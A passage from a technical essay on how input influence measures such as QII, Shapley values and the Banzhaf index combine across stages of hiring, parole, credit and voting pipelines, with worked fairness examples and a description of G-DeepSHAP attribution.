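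Changing the stages one after the other still makes the effects add up, but the split depends on the order. With the cutoff at 62, giving stage two the new value first has no effect, and then giving it to stage one as well adds 0.4. In the opposite order, the 0.4 is attributed to stage two. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the same ambiguity for direct and indirect effects, where there are two exact ways to split the total, which differ in where they count the interaction. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of reversing the change. This becomes an ordinary sum in linear models, because reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, but a cutoff isn't linear.

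A cutoff can also make a small influence much larger, which may seem to contradict the finding that influence can't grow when stage two receives only stage one's output. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company whose past hiring rates were 49% for women and 51% for men. It trains a model that uses only gender, so every woman gets a score of 0.49 and every man gets 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

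The *chance* of a change can't grow. Half of the applicants are women, so redrawing gender changes both the score and the hiring decision half the time. But the *size* of the change grows from 0.02 in the score to 1 in the decision. Plecko and Bareinboim measure this growth with the "margin complement", which is the decision minus the score. It is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, so the cutoff accounts for 98 percentage points of the hiring gap and the score for the other 2. A cutoff can also hide a large difference in scores. If women scored 0.6 and men 0.9, the company would hire everyone.

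How the analyst measures the size of a change also matters. Suppose two stages each score people with a degree 1 and people without one 0.9, and the final score is the product of the two. Acquiring a degree raises each stage's score by 0.1 and the final score by 0.19, which is within the sum of 0.2. But if the analyst squares the changes, as permutation importance does for a perfect predictor, the stages contribute 0.01 each and the final change is 0.036, almost double their sum. Samorodnitsky and Trevisan show that, for scores between −1 and 1, the sum of squared changes must be multiplied by the number of functions (here, stages) to give a valid limit, and that a limit this loose is sometimes needed.

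### Shapley values and gaps between groups

The upper limit holds when a set of inputs is redrawn together, because the proof works for any altered record. The limit doesn't hold for Shapley values, which average the differences in influence between such sets.

Let $A$ and $B$ be independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Stage one outputs $A$ XOR $B$. Stage two reads that output and $B$, and outputs their XOR, which always equals $A$. The quantity of interest is the chance that the output changes when inputs are redrawn. At stage one, redrawing $A$, $B$ or both changes the output half the time, so the two inputs split that 1/2 equally and each has a Shapley value of 1/4. Stage two doesn't read $A$, so $A$'s Shapley value there is zero when stage one's output is held fixed. But the final output depends only on $A$, so $A$'s Shapley value for the whole system is 1/2, twice the sum of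 its stage values. An auditor who wants the guarantee should therefore add up average QIIs rather than Shapley values.

The limit also fails for group disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. Half of the men have both a degree and experience, and the other half have neither. Half of the women have only a degree, and the other half have only experience. Stage one passes people with a degree, and stage two passes people with experience.

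When applied to all applicants, each rule passes 50% of the men and 50% of the women, so neither stage has a gap. Redrawing degrees doesn't create a gap at stage one, and stage two doesn't use them, so the degree field has no influence on the gap at either stage. Yet the company hires 50 men and no women. If an analyst redraws degrees and runs the whole pipeline, the company hires an average of 25 men and 25 women. The degree field's influence on the final gap is $0.5-0=0.5$, while its influences on the two stage gaps sum to zero.

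The proof above counts people whose decisions change, but a gap is a difference between rates, so changes in opposite directions cancel within each group. Testing stage two on the 100 interviewees wouldn't have revealed the role of degrees either. That test would show a 100-point gap caused entirely by experience, since all the male interviewees have experience and none of the women do. By symmetry, though, degrees and experience have the same end-to-end influence on the gap.

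A weaker limit does survive. The influence on a gap can't be larger than the change in one group's approval rate plus the change in the other's, and a rate can't change by more than the share of people whose decisions change. So

$$|\iota^Y_{\text{disp}}(i)|\le P(\text{decision changes}\mid X\in Y)+P(\text{decision changes}\mid X\notin Y),$$

and each term on the right is at most the sum of the stage influences within that group. In the example, the degree field has a stage influence of 1/2 within each group, all of it at stage one. The limit is therefore 1, which is correct but not much use when the largest possible gap is also 1.

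*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) presents a related result about fairness. In one group, everyone is moderately qualified and has a 75% chance of acceptance each time they apply. In the other, half have a 50% chance and half are certain to get in, so the average is also 75%. If people apply twice and need only one acceptance, the rates are 93.75% for the first group and 87.5% for the second. If they need both acceptances, as in a filtering pipeline, the rates are 56.25% and 62.5%, so the second group has the advantage. The combined result depends on how chances vary within each group, which the averages for each stage don't show.

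### Filtering pipelines

In a filtering pipeline, the auditor has to decide which people to test stage two on and where to get the replacement values. These choices change the answer even in the simple hiring example, where stage two hires people with $T$ or $R$.

| People tested | Source of replacement values | Influence of $T$ on hiring |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants, as if everyone got an interview | All applicants | 1/4 |
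| Interviewees | All applicants | 1/4 |
| Interviewees | Interviewees | 2/9 |
| All applicants, with the actual interview decisions held fixed | All applicants | 3/16 |

The 2/9 is the product of 4/9 and 1/2. Two thirds of the interviewees passed the test, so a replacement result drawn from among them differs from the original 4/9 of the time, and the test result matters only for the half without references. The 3/16 is lower than 1/4 because a quarter of the applicants never get an interview, so no change to the hiring stage alone can help them.

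The first and last rows match a distinction that Pearl illustrates with a drug that works only with aspirin. In his example, the patient takes aspirin only if given the drug. The drug has no direct effect if the analyst holds aspirin at zero, the patient's level without the drug, but it does if the analyst sets aspirin to some other level. Similarly, a fact that would win someone the job at interview has no effect at the hiring stage if the analyst holds fixed the decision not to interview them.

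The last row gives the tightest upper limit. If the interview decision stays the same but the final result changes, the applicant must have been interviewed, so only interviewees count at stage two. The limit for $T$ is then $1/4+3/16=7/16$, while its actual influence is 3/8. The same correction applies to the earlier example, where a test result changes 30% of interview decisions and 20% of hiring decisions among interviewees. If 40% of applicants get an interview, the hiring stage adds only 8% of applicants, so the limit is 38% rather than 50%.

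The replacement values must come from all applicants, or the limit can fail. Suppose half the applicants have experience, and they are the only ones who passed the test. The company interviews applicants with experience and hires the interviewees who passed. Both stage influences are zero, because the interview rule doesn't use the test result, and redrawing the result from among interviewees, who all passed, never changes it. But redrawing it from all applicants and running the whole pipeline changes the final result a quarter of the time. Those changes involve experienced people who failed the test, and the population has no such people. Whether the changes should count depends on whether a program should be tested on combinations of inputs that don't occur, such as pregnant men.

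Stage two may not be able to process replacement records. QII relies on querying the classifier on records outside the dataset, as *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) points out, but in a filtering pipeline some of the data for such records doesn't exist. If the hiring rule uses an interview score, applicants rejected at stage one don't have one. An auditor can redraw an applicant's test result and find that they would now get an interview, but still can't tell whether they would get the job. The end-to-end influence then depends on a guess about how people who were never interviewed would have scored.

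Some stages also take place before any applicant's data arrives. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits the seven-stage recruitment pipeline of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns an analyst, and the analyst chooses keywords. The platform then searches for candidates and returns filtered profiles, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews and decides. Every profile field has zero influence on the first three stages because they don't use candidates' profiles. But the keywords determine which fields matter in the search, and nobody documents how the analyst chooses them. QII measures how candidates' data affects decisions under a given set of keywords, so an auditor would have to vary the keywords separately to measure their effect.

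### Cumulative pipelines

In the parole example, a fact such as a defendant's age can affect the risk score, the sentence and the parole board's decision. Its end-to-end influence is at most the sum of its influences on the score, on the sentence with the score held fixed, and on the board's decision with both held fixed. If the board reads only the score and the sentence, the last of these is zero. The effects can also oppose each other, for instance if being young raises the risk score but leads the judge to give a shorter sentence.

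Measuring stage influence creates impossible people in a new way. If an analyst redraws a 20-year-old's age and gets 60, but holds the risk score fixed, the judge's stage receives a 60-year-old with a score computed for someone aged 20. Such a person may not exist, even if age is independent of every other fact in the original data. Measuring end-to-end influence avoids this mismatch because the first stage recomputes the score using the new age.

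*AgentSoV* (2026) measured how inputs at each stage affected later stages in chains of AI agents, using its own measure of influence rather than QII. The tests used BFCL, a benchmark for calling software tools. Inputs one stage before a failure had a mean influence of 0.177 on the stage that failed, inputs two stages before had 0.207, and most inputs further back had less. If hiring or parole pipelines behaved similarly, the upper limit would usually be far too high for early inputs, but software agents making tool calls are weak evidence about either.

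### Informed pipelines

In an informed pipeline, redrawing one person's record can change other people's results. Suppose a company gives preference to women at the final stage if fewer than three of its ten applicants are women. If there are exactly three, changing one woman's recorded gender to male triggers the preference for the other two. Average QII for gender doesn't include their results.

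Competition for a fixed number of places has the same effect, because the lowest score that earns a place depends on everyone who applied. Such competition is normal in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes hiring pipelines as typically having several stages and limited capacity.

*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) extends QII to rankings by using a person's rank, or their presence among the top few, as the quantity of interest. An input can influence a person's score without influencing their rank. In the paper's example, a college scores eight applicants with a weight of 0.4 on grades, 0.4 on a standardised test and 0.2 on an essay, and interviews the top four. Dia is third with a score of 4.4. If her essay mark rises from 4 to 5, her score rises to 4.6 but she stays third.

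In the same data, a change in one applicant's marks can alter another's result. Eli and Fay both score 4.2, and Eli has the fourth place. If Fay's essay mark rises from 3 to 4, her score becomes 4.4 and she takes the place from Eli, whose record hasn't changed. With a fixed number of places, anyone who moves onto the shortlist pushes someone else off it. Average QII counts only the result of the person whose record changed, so it misses half of the changed results.

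The choice between score and rank can also affect which input looks most important. In a ranking of 189 US computer science departments, Pliatsika and colleagues find that interdisciplinary research contributes most to Texas A&M's score, but research on computer systems contributes most to its rank of 34th. An auditor could therefore give bad advice by measuring influence on the stage-one scores and assuming it is the same for the shortlist.

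An auditor can restore the upper limit by treating the whole pool of applicants as a single record. Fay's essay mark is then one input among many, and Eli's result is a quantity of interest. The influence of her mark on his result is at most its chance of changing anything stage one passes on, plus its chance of changing his result with everything stage one passes on held fixed. The auditor now has to rerun the process for the whole pool and test far more inputs. The order of applications may also be an input, although no applicant's record contains it. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a company that interviews candidates in sequence and stops when it accepts someone, where people who hear about the job through friends at the company get considered first.

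### Looping pipelines

To apply the upper limit to a loop, one has to unroll it, treating each round as a new stage. Suppose someone applies for credit every year, and a single refusal damages their credit score so badly that every later lender refuses them too. An applicant with no past refusals gets credit if they own property or have a high income that year. Half of all people own property, and whether a person owns property never changes. Each person has a 50% chance of a high income in any year, independently of everything else.

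Each year, property has an average QII of 1/4 on the lender's rule for people with undamaged scores. After $K$ years, a person still has access to credit if they own property or had a high income every year. The end-to-end influence is $\frac12(1-2^{-K})$ for property and $2^{-(K+1)}$ for the first year's income.

| Years | Influence of property | Influence of first year's income | Upper limit for property |
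|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.063 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.016 | 1.25 |

The upper limit grows by 1/4 every year and soon exceeds 1, after which it is useless. The actual influence of property levels off just below 0.5, the highest average QII possible for a fact true of half the population. Lenders look at property every year, so it can affect the outcome each time, while the first year's income matters less and less.

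The answer also depends on whether the analyst redraws an input once or in every round. A wrong entry in a credit file might affect only one year's score, but a lender that uses gender will probably use it every time. If the analyst redraws only the starting score, and each later score depends on the previous one and on facts that stay the same, the chance that the scores with and without the redraw differ can't grow from one round to the next, because once they are equal, they stay equal.

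The size of the difference can still grow. A lender that requires a score of 620 will refuse an applicant with 618. If the refusal lowers the applicant's score by 40 points, the gap grows from 2 points to 42 by the next application. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) summarises recent research in which small disparities between groups compound through chains of models and through loops where a model refines its own output. Average QII could stay constant or fall while this happens, so an auditor of a loop should also measure how large the differences become.

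## When effects multiply across stages

Both stages used the same input in the hiring examples where one pair of stage influences led to four different end-to-end influences. If each input feeds only one first-stage decision, and the inputs to different decisions are independent, the end-to-end influence is exactly the product of the stage influences. The worked examples below are original unless a source is given.

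### A product rule for separate inputs

Suppose a process makes several yes/no decisions at its first stage, each from its own part of the record, and the parts are independent of one another. A final rule then uses only the results of those decisions. The analyst redraws one input to one first-stage decision.

The final decision changes only if the redraw changes the first-stage result and that result is pivotal for the final decision. Whether the result changes depends only on its own part of the record, and whether it is pivotal depends only on the other parts. The two events are therefore independent. If $a$ is the input's average QII on the first-stage result and $q$ is the probability that the result is pivotal, the end-to-end influence is

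$$e=a\times q.$$

An auditor may not know $q$, but may have measured the average QII of the first-stage result itself, $b$, by redrawing it as if it were an ordinary input to the final rule. If a share $p$ of cases pass the first-stage decision, such a redraw changes the result with probability $2p(1-p)$, so $b=2p(1-p)\,q$ and

$$e=\frac{a\,b}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The divisor $2p(1-p)$ is the chance that two random people get different first-stage results, so it is also the influence of redrawing all the inputs to that decision together. The ratio $a/2p(1-p)$ therefore compares one input's influence with that of all the first-stage inputs together. Multiplying this ratio by the influence of the first-stage result on the final decision gives the input's end-to-end influence. If the auditor also divides influences on the final decision by the same formula, with the final approval rate as $p$, the divided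 end-to-end figure is the product of the divided figures for each stage. This works for any number of nested levels.

In *A composition theorem for the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture*, O'Donnell and Tan (2013) prove an equivalent rule for the sum of all the inputs' influences. They divide by the variance of the first-stage result, which is $4p(1-p)$ when the two answers are 1 and −1. Their measure of influence is twice the average QII. *Improved Lower Bounds for the Fourier Entropy/Influence Conjecture via Lexicographic Functions* (2017) calls the ratio the "unbiased total influence".

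A company runs two assessments and hires the applicants who pass both. To pass the skills assessment, an applicant must pass a coding test and a written test. To pass the reference check, both referees must be positive. Half of all applicants succeed at each of the four, independently. Redrawing the coding result changes the skills result for 1/4 of applicants, and the skills result matters only for the 1/4 who pass the reference check, so the coding test has an end-to-end influence of 1/16. The skills result has a pass rate of 1/4, so redrawing it changes it for 3/8 of applicants, and its average QII is $3/8\times1/4=3/32$. Multiplying the two QIIs without the correction gives $1/4\times3/32=3/128$, which is less than half the correct value. Dividing by 3/8 gives 1/16.

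The rule is especially simple for a filtering pipeline whose stages use separate, independent inputs. A stage's result decides the final outcome for exactly those applicants who would pass every other stage, so an input's end-to-end influence is its stage influence times the other stages' pass rates. If a company interviews 20% of applicants and hires 10% of the interviewees, a fact with an influence of 0.1 on the interview decision has an end-to-end influence of 0.01. A fact with the same influence on the hiring rule has an end-to-end influence of 0.02, because the interview stage has a higher pass rate than the hiring stage. Adding stage influences would give an upper limit of 0.1 for both.

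Multiplying the effects can give the wrong answer when independence fails, though. Suppose 20% of applicants have a degree, and the same 20% have experience. The company interviews people with a degree and hires the interviewees with experience. The degree field has an average QII of 0.32 on the interview decision, and 20% of applicants satisfy the hiring rule, so the product is 0.064, but the actual end-to-end influence is 0.16. Only applicants with experience can be affected, and they all have degrees, which a redraw removes 80% of the time.

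### Elections in two tiers

Voting theorists have had a version of this rule since the 1970s. They calculate the probability that one voter would decide the result if everyone else voted yes or no by tossing a coin. This probability is the voter's Banzhaf index in the game where a group of yes-voters is worth 1 if it can pass the proposal and 0 if it can't. As with any input set by a fair coin, the probability is twice the average QII.

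Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that the Banzhaf index is a derivative of the game's multilinear extension. This extension is the function $w(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ that gives the chance that a proposal passes if each voter $i$ votes yes with probability $x_i$, independently of the others. Its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the probability that voter $i$ is pivotal, which equals the Banzhaf index when every $x_i$ is 1/2.

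Now suppose that each district votes on how its delegate will vote in a council. If $h$ is the extension of the council's game and $w_j$ that of district $j$, the chain rule of calculus gives, for a voter $i$ in district $j$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,h(w_1,\dots,w_k)=\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_j}(w_1,\dots,w_k)\times\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

When every voter has a 1/2 chance of voting yes, the last factor is the voter's Banzhaf index within the district. The other factor is the delegate's chance of being pivotal, given how often the other districts vote yes. If they all vote yes half the time, this chance is the delegate's Banzhaf index, and the voter's overall index is the product of the two. Owen's paper derives this composition theorem and uses extensions of it to approximate voting power in US presidential elections, where people's votes count through their state's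 electors.

*The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games* (Haimanko, 2017) gives the exact conditions. No voter may belong to two districts, and each district's vote must be constant-sum. For an ordinary vote, constant-sum means that however the district splits into two camps, exactly one camp can win. A majority vote among an odd number of people satisfies this and makes yes and no equally likely.

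Multiplying the indices gives the wrong answer when the votes require unanimity. Suppose two districts have two voters each, and both the districts and the council need unanimity to say yes. Every voter has an index of 1/2 in the district, and every delegate has an index of 1/2 in the council, so the product is 1/4. But a voter decides the result only if the other three all vote yes, so the true value is 1/8. The delegate's factor should be 1/4, because the other district votes yes only a quarter of the time. The company's two assessments follow the same rule, and 1/8 is indeed twice the coding test's QII of 1/16.

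The requirement matters because few selection stages pass exactly half of the candidates. An auditor can still use the product rule, but has to calculate how often a stage's result is pivotal at the actual pass rates.

Dubey, Einy and Haimanko proved a kind of converse in *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005). They showed that the Banzhaf index is the only measure of voting power that satisfies positivity, transfer and composition. Positivity means that no voter has negative power and at least one has positive power. Transfer means that when more groups become able to win, the change in each voter's power depends only on which groups those are. Composition is the product rule, limited to suitable district votes because the unanimity example shows that even the Banzhaf index doesn't multiply for every kind.

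The product rule also requires the first-stage result to be a yes or a no. *Multilinear extensions and values for multichoice games* (2010) shows that the rule fails for the Banzhaf value in games where players can choose between several levels of participation. Grades cause a similar problem in a pipeline. Suppose a screener gives grade 3 to applicants with a licence, and gives the rest grade 2 if they have references and grade 1 if they don't. The company interviews only those with grade 3. References affect the grade, and the grade decides who gets an interview, but references have no influence on that decision. The same could happen in the municipality's hiring process, where a recruiter scores CVs on a four-grade scale.

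### Five voters and two indices

The Shapley value, which Datta and colleagues chose for QII, doesn't follow the product rule even when the Banzhaf index does. Suppose voters a, b and c decide by majority how one council seat votes, and that seat, d and e then decide the outcome by majority.

Voter a is pivotal when b and c disagree and d and e also disagree. If every vote is a coin toss, each disagreement has probability 1/2, so a's Banzhaf index is 1/4. Multiplying a's index in the vote for the seat (1/2) by the seat's index in the council (1/2) also gives 1/4, so the product is correct.

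If the voters join the yes side one at a time in a random order, a voter's Shapley value is the probability that their arrival wins the vote. Voter a's arrival wins it when exactly one of b and c, and exactly one of d and e, have already joined. There are four such pairs of earlier voters. Each pair comes first, followed by a, in $2!\times2!=4$ of the 120 possible orders, so a's Shapley value is $16/120=2/15$. Multiplying the Shapley values from the two stages would instead give 1/9, because a has 1/3 in the vote for the seat and the seat has 1/3 in the council.

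| | Banzhaf index | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c, each | 1/4 | 2/15 |
| d and e, each | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| Sum over all five voters | 7/4 | 1 |
| Product of the two stages for a | 1/4 | 1/9 |

To see why the product is too small, suppose each voter arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and a arrives at time $t$. Exactly one of b and c has arrived by then with probability $2t(1-t)$, and the same goes for d and e. Both are likely if a arrives near the middle and unlikely if a arrives near either end, so they tend to happen together. Averaging over $t$ gives

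$$\int_0^1 [2t(1-t)]^2\,dt=\frac{2}{15}>\frac19=\left(\int_0^1 2t(1-t)\,dt\right)^2.$$

The Banzhaf index uses only the midpoint, $t=1/2$, where there is nothing to average.

The Shapley values and Banzhaf indices in the table are also QII results if all five inputs are "yes" and the analyst takes the replacement values from one fixed record in which all five are "no". So an analyst who switches from the Shapley value, which is recommended for QII, to the Banzhaf index gets influences that multiply across stages (under the conditions above) but no longer sum to the total influence.

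Even the Banzhaf index can fail to multiply across stages when inputs are redrawn at random. Suppose nine voters are split into three districts of three, with a majority vote in each district and then among the three winners. The value of a set of voters is the chance that redrawing their votes changes the final result. Multiplying the indices for the two stages and correcting for pass rates gives 0.0488 for each voter, but the true figure is 0.0455. The Banzhaf index includes cases where only some of the votes in another district are redrawn, and a partial redraw of a district doesn't behave like a redraw of a single vote. Average QII for one input avoids this complication.

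In *The algebraic structures of social organizations*, Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio (2026) give a general formula for the Shapley value of a nested game, which yields the same 2/15. They note that Shapley already knew his value was incompatible with composition, and that Owen later designed a variant to fix this. Owen's variant uses only orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. In the five-voter example, it gives a, b and c 1/9 each, and d and e 1/3 each. These values follow the product rule and still sum to 1.

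The drawback is that the influence the variant assigns depends on how the process is organised as well as on what it decides. Suppose a company hires only people who have all four of its required qualifications. If it checks them all at once, each qualification gets a Shapley value of 1/4. If it checks three first and passes on a single result, Owen's variant gives those three 1/6 each and the fourth 1/2, although the company hires the same people. A company could therefore make a sensitive input look less influential by moving it into a larger first-stage group.

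### Fairness factors that multiply

The theorem in *Fair Pipelines* is also a product rule, but for fairness between groups. Under equal opportunity, a standard definition of fairness, qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in every group. Bower and colleagues add a factor to this definition so that a company can favour a minority to correct for a known bias. A decision is $(1+\varepsilon)$-equal opportunity if qualified members of the minority have at least $1+\varepsilon$ times the acceptance rate of qualified members of the majority.

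Their theorem about hiring has three assumptions. In each of the first two, "good hires" means people who are qualified for the job itself.

1. Good hires from the minority get an interview at a rate at least $1+\varepsilon$ times that of good hires from the majority.
2. Among the good hires who get an interview, the minority gets the job at a rate at least $1+\delta$ times the majority's.
3. Nobody gets the job without an interview.

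By the third assumption, the chance that a good hire gets the job is the chance of an interview times the chance of getting the job after an interview. The first is at least $1+\varepsilon$ times as large for the minority, and the second is at least $1+\delta$ times as large. The whole pipeline therefore has a fairness factor of at least $(1+\varepsilon)(1+\delta)$.

This proof doesn't require the stages to use independent inputs, because the second factor covers only people who passed the first stage. The same approach doesn't work for influence, because redrawing an input can change who gets an interview, and the original interviewees may not be the people whose results change.

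Bower and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally likely to be qualified. The company interviews 20 people and hires two. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Interview factor | Hiring factor | Majority interviewed | Minority interviewed | Majority hired | Minority hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
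| 3 | 1/3 | 15 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 19.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The expected result is the same whichever stage applies the preference, and Bower and colleagues found that its variance was also the same in their simulations. They suggest that this could matter for policy, since the public may accept a preference at the interview stage more readily than one in hiring.

They also warn that a later stage can't always repair an unfair first one, and the last row shows why. If the company decided on each minority applicant's interview independently, it would interview no minority applicants about 48% of the time, and the hiring factor of 3 would then have no effect.

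### The weak point in the first assumption

Bower and colleagues call the first assumption "a bit troublesome" because it means judging the interview stage by the hiring stage's standard. Whoever chooses the interviewees may have only CVs to judge by. Some people would do the job well but have a poor CV because nobody taught them how to write one.

Suppose 80% of good hires from the majority have a good CV, compared with 40% of those from the minority. The company interviews everyone with a good CV and hires every interviewee who would do the job well. Each stage treats the groups identically by its own standard. But good hires from the majority get the job 80% of the time and those from the minority only 40%, so the pipeline has a fairness factor of 1/2, not 1.

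Bower and colleagues point out that the assumption is more reasonable if one organisation controls both stages and uses the same standard throughout. It would still be hard to check, because the company never finds out how most of the people it didn't interview would have done.

### When later decisions depend on who remains

The 2020 study by Dwork and colleagues deals with individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances. The difference between two people's chances may not exceed the distance between them, a measure of how much they differ for the task. In the pipelines they study, a first stage selects a group and a second stage scores its members, and each person's score may depend on who else is in the group.

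A short counterexample shows that two fair stages can make an arbitrarily unfair pipeline. Everyone belongs to a fixed group, and the first stage selects one group at random, with equal chances, so everyone has the same chance of selection. If the selected group is a particular favoured one, the second stage gives all its members a score of 1, and otherwise it gives everyone 0. Members of the selected group always get the same score, so the second stage is fair within any group it scores. Yet two nearly identical people in different groups can have completely different prospects.

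The same can happen when a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. The company could put minority candidates on teams with more qualified majority candidates, so that the minority candidates are rarely promoted. Dwork and colleagues note that this could be malicious or come from a well-meant policy of giving every minority employee a mentor on the team. They prove that the problem goes away if similar people have similar chances of being placed with each kind of colleague. The first stage can then be fair for a range of later scoring rules.

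Whether an input can have influence overall but none at either stage in the same way depends on the quantity of interest. Suppose the two groups are people with even and odd application numbers, a coin toss selects one group, and only the even group gets a score of 1 if selected. Changing someone's number from even to odd leaves their chance of selection at 1/2 and makes no difference to the score within the selected group. The number therefore has no influence at either stage, but the change reduces the person's overall chance of a score of 1 from 1/2 to zero.

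Counting changed decisions gives a different result. If the analyst uses the same coin toss before and after the redraw, changing the application number switches whether the person gets selected. The number's average QII is 1/2 on selection and 1/4 on the final score, so the upper limit holds. An auditor would miss the number's role by comparing only selection rates, but would find it at stage one by rerunning individual cases with the same random draws.

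Dwork and colleagues also show how a low chance of selection can hide unfairness. In their example, Alice and Bob are similar candidates who have the same chance of joining a company but never join together. Suppose that chance is 10%, and that Alice would certainly be promoted if she joined, while Bob certainly wouldn't be if he did. Their overall chances of promotion differ by only 10 percentage points, which may be within the permitted distance, but their chances after joining differ by 100 points. The product rule shrinks influence in the same way, since a fact with a large influence at the second stage has little end-to-end influence if few people get that far. For someone who has already reached the second stage, the influence at that stage is more relevant.

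### What fairness doesn't say about influence

Group membership can influence who gets the job even when the overall result is fair. In the third row of the table from Bower and colleagues, both groups have a 2% chance of getting the job, so their factor is 1. But the company interviews 1/2 of the minority and hires 4% of those interviewees, while it interviews 1/6 of the majority and hires 12% of those. Suppose the company uses one random number for each decision, and the analyst keeps these numbers fixed when changing an applicant's group. A successful minority applicant would also have got the job as a majority applicant only if the first number was below 1/6. This is true in a third of cases, so the other two thirds would have failed if the company had recorded them as majority. By the same calculation, two thirds of the successful majority applicants would have failed as minority applicants.

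Zero influence does not imply fairness either. The moving company's classifier never uses gender, but it approves 60% of the men and 20% of the women. If the job really only requires lifting 30 kilograms, and all the applicants can do that, qualified women are a third as likely as qualified men to be approved.

Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, find a similar gap between stages and outcomes in recommender systems, such as those that suggest jobs. A retrieval stage narrows millions of items to hundreds or thousands. Several models then predict how the user will respond to each one, such as by clicking on a job or applying for it. A final stage adds up the predictions with fixed weights and shows the item with the highest total.

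When users in two groups otherwise look the same to a recommendation system, there is a proven upper limit on how much more one group benefits from the recommendations than the other. The limit is the sum of two parts, one from errors in the models and one from using weights that don't match what each group wants. Perfect models therefore don't guarantee equal benefits. Suppose one group cares only about finding jobs worth clicking on and another only about jobs worth applying for, and the system gives nearly all the weight to clicks. It may show everyone a job with a 90% chance of a click and a 10% chance of an application. The second group then gets far less of what it wants, even if the models predict both chances exactly.

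Hsu and colleagues also show that the retrieval stage can be a bottleneck. Even with perfect models and the right weights for everyone, a group is worse off if retrieval finds worse items for it, since later stages can't recommend items they never receive. They assume the system doesn't tailor its models to demographic groups, because treating people differently by group raises legal concerns about discrimination. If no stage takes group membership as an input, membership has a QII of zero at every stage, however large the gap in benefits between groups.

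## Passing credit back through a chain of models

In general, the influences measured at each stage don't add up to the end-to-end influence, and their product equals it only under strict conditions. An analyst can avoid this problem by starting from the total, such as the known difference between two applicants' final scores. The analyst divides this difference among the inputs of the last model, then divides each intermediate score's share among the inputs that produced it, and so on back to the original data. Researchers call such a division an attribution and call the shares "credit". The credit sums to the same total at every stage, so the analyst doesn't have to combine separate stage influences.

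The difficulty lies in how to divide the total, because methods that all conserve it can give the same input very different shares.

### One reference case at a time

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee describe a method called G-DeepSHAP:

1. The analyst picks a reference case, such as another applicant, and runs both people through the whole chain, keeping every intermediate score.
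2. The analyst divides the difference between the two final outputs among the last model's inputs, using the Shapley value or a fast approximation to it. Some of these inputs are scores from earlier models.
3. The analyst passes each score's credit back to the inputs of the model that produced it, in proportion to what each input contributed to the difference in that score.
4. The analyst repeats this with other reference cases and averages the results.

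Step 3 uses what Chen and colleagues call the generalized rescale rule. Let $\Delta s$ be the difference between the two people's values of score $s$, and let $C_s$ be the credit $s$ received from the last model. If input $i$ accounts for $a_i(s)$ of the difference in $s$, its credit is

$$c_i=\sum_s a_i(s)\,\frac{C_s}{\Delta s}.$$

For example, if a credit score differs by 40 points and receives 0.2 of the final difference, each point is worth 0.005. An input that accounts for 30 of the 40 points gets 0.15.

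The contributions $a_i(s)$ sum to $\Delta s$, so the credit passed back from $s$ sums to $C_s$ and the rule conserves the total. If both people have the same score, $\Delta s$ is zero and the method sets the fraction to zero. This loses no credit, because a score that doesn't differ gets none from the last model. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the total stays the same through a chain of any length.

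They use many reference cases because a single one can bias the result. When they explained an image classifier using an all-black image as the reference, black pixels got little credit even where they mattered, because they matched the reference. With 1,000 training images as references, dark pixels got a large share of the credit.

As with QII, the choice of references determines what the attribution explains. For a model that predicts mortality, comparing a 74-year-old man with the general population gave much of the credit to his age and sex. Comparing him only with other older men gave no credit to sex and more to physical activity. If the references come from the whole population, G-DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley version of QII for the individual's final score.

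### Why the stage boundary matters

The approximation can be poor when stages interact. Suppose a company runs three checks on an applicant, records each as 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and multiplies the results, so the applicant succeeds only by passing all three. The first stage computes $s=x_1x_2$ and the second computes $s\cdot z$. The reference person failed every check and gets an output of 0, while the applicant passed every check and gets 1.

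At the last stage, $s$ and $z$ play the same role and get 1/2 each. At the first stage, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each account for half of the change in $s$, so each gets half of the credit for $s$, or 1/4. For the whole calculation, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3, because the three are interchangeable.

| How the company organises the calculation | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Credit to $z$ |
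|---|---|---|---|
| First stage multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| First stage multiplies $x_2$ and $z$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One stage multiplies all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In every row, the total is 1 and the company accepts the same people, but the split depends on where one stage ends and the next begins. Owen's variant of the Shapley value, which also depends on how the stages are organised, gives the same splits.

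Chen and colleagues show that G-DeepSHAP gives exact Shapley values if every model in the chain is linear. In a two-stage chain, only the last model needs to be linear, provided the first-stage attributions are exact. Each point of a given first-stage score then changes the final output by the same amount, whatever the reference case. Because Shapley values are additive, weighting the first-stage attributions by these amounts and summing them gives exact values for the whole chain.

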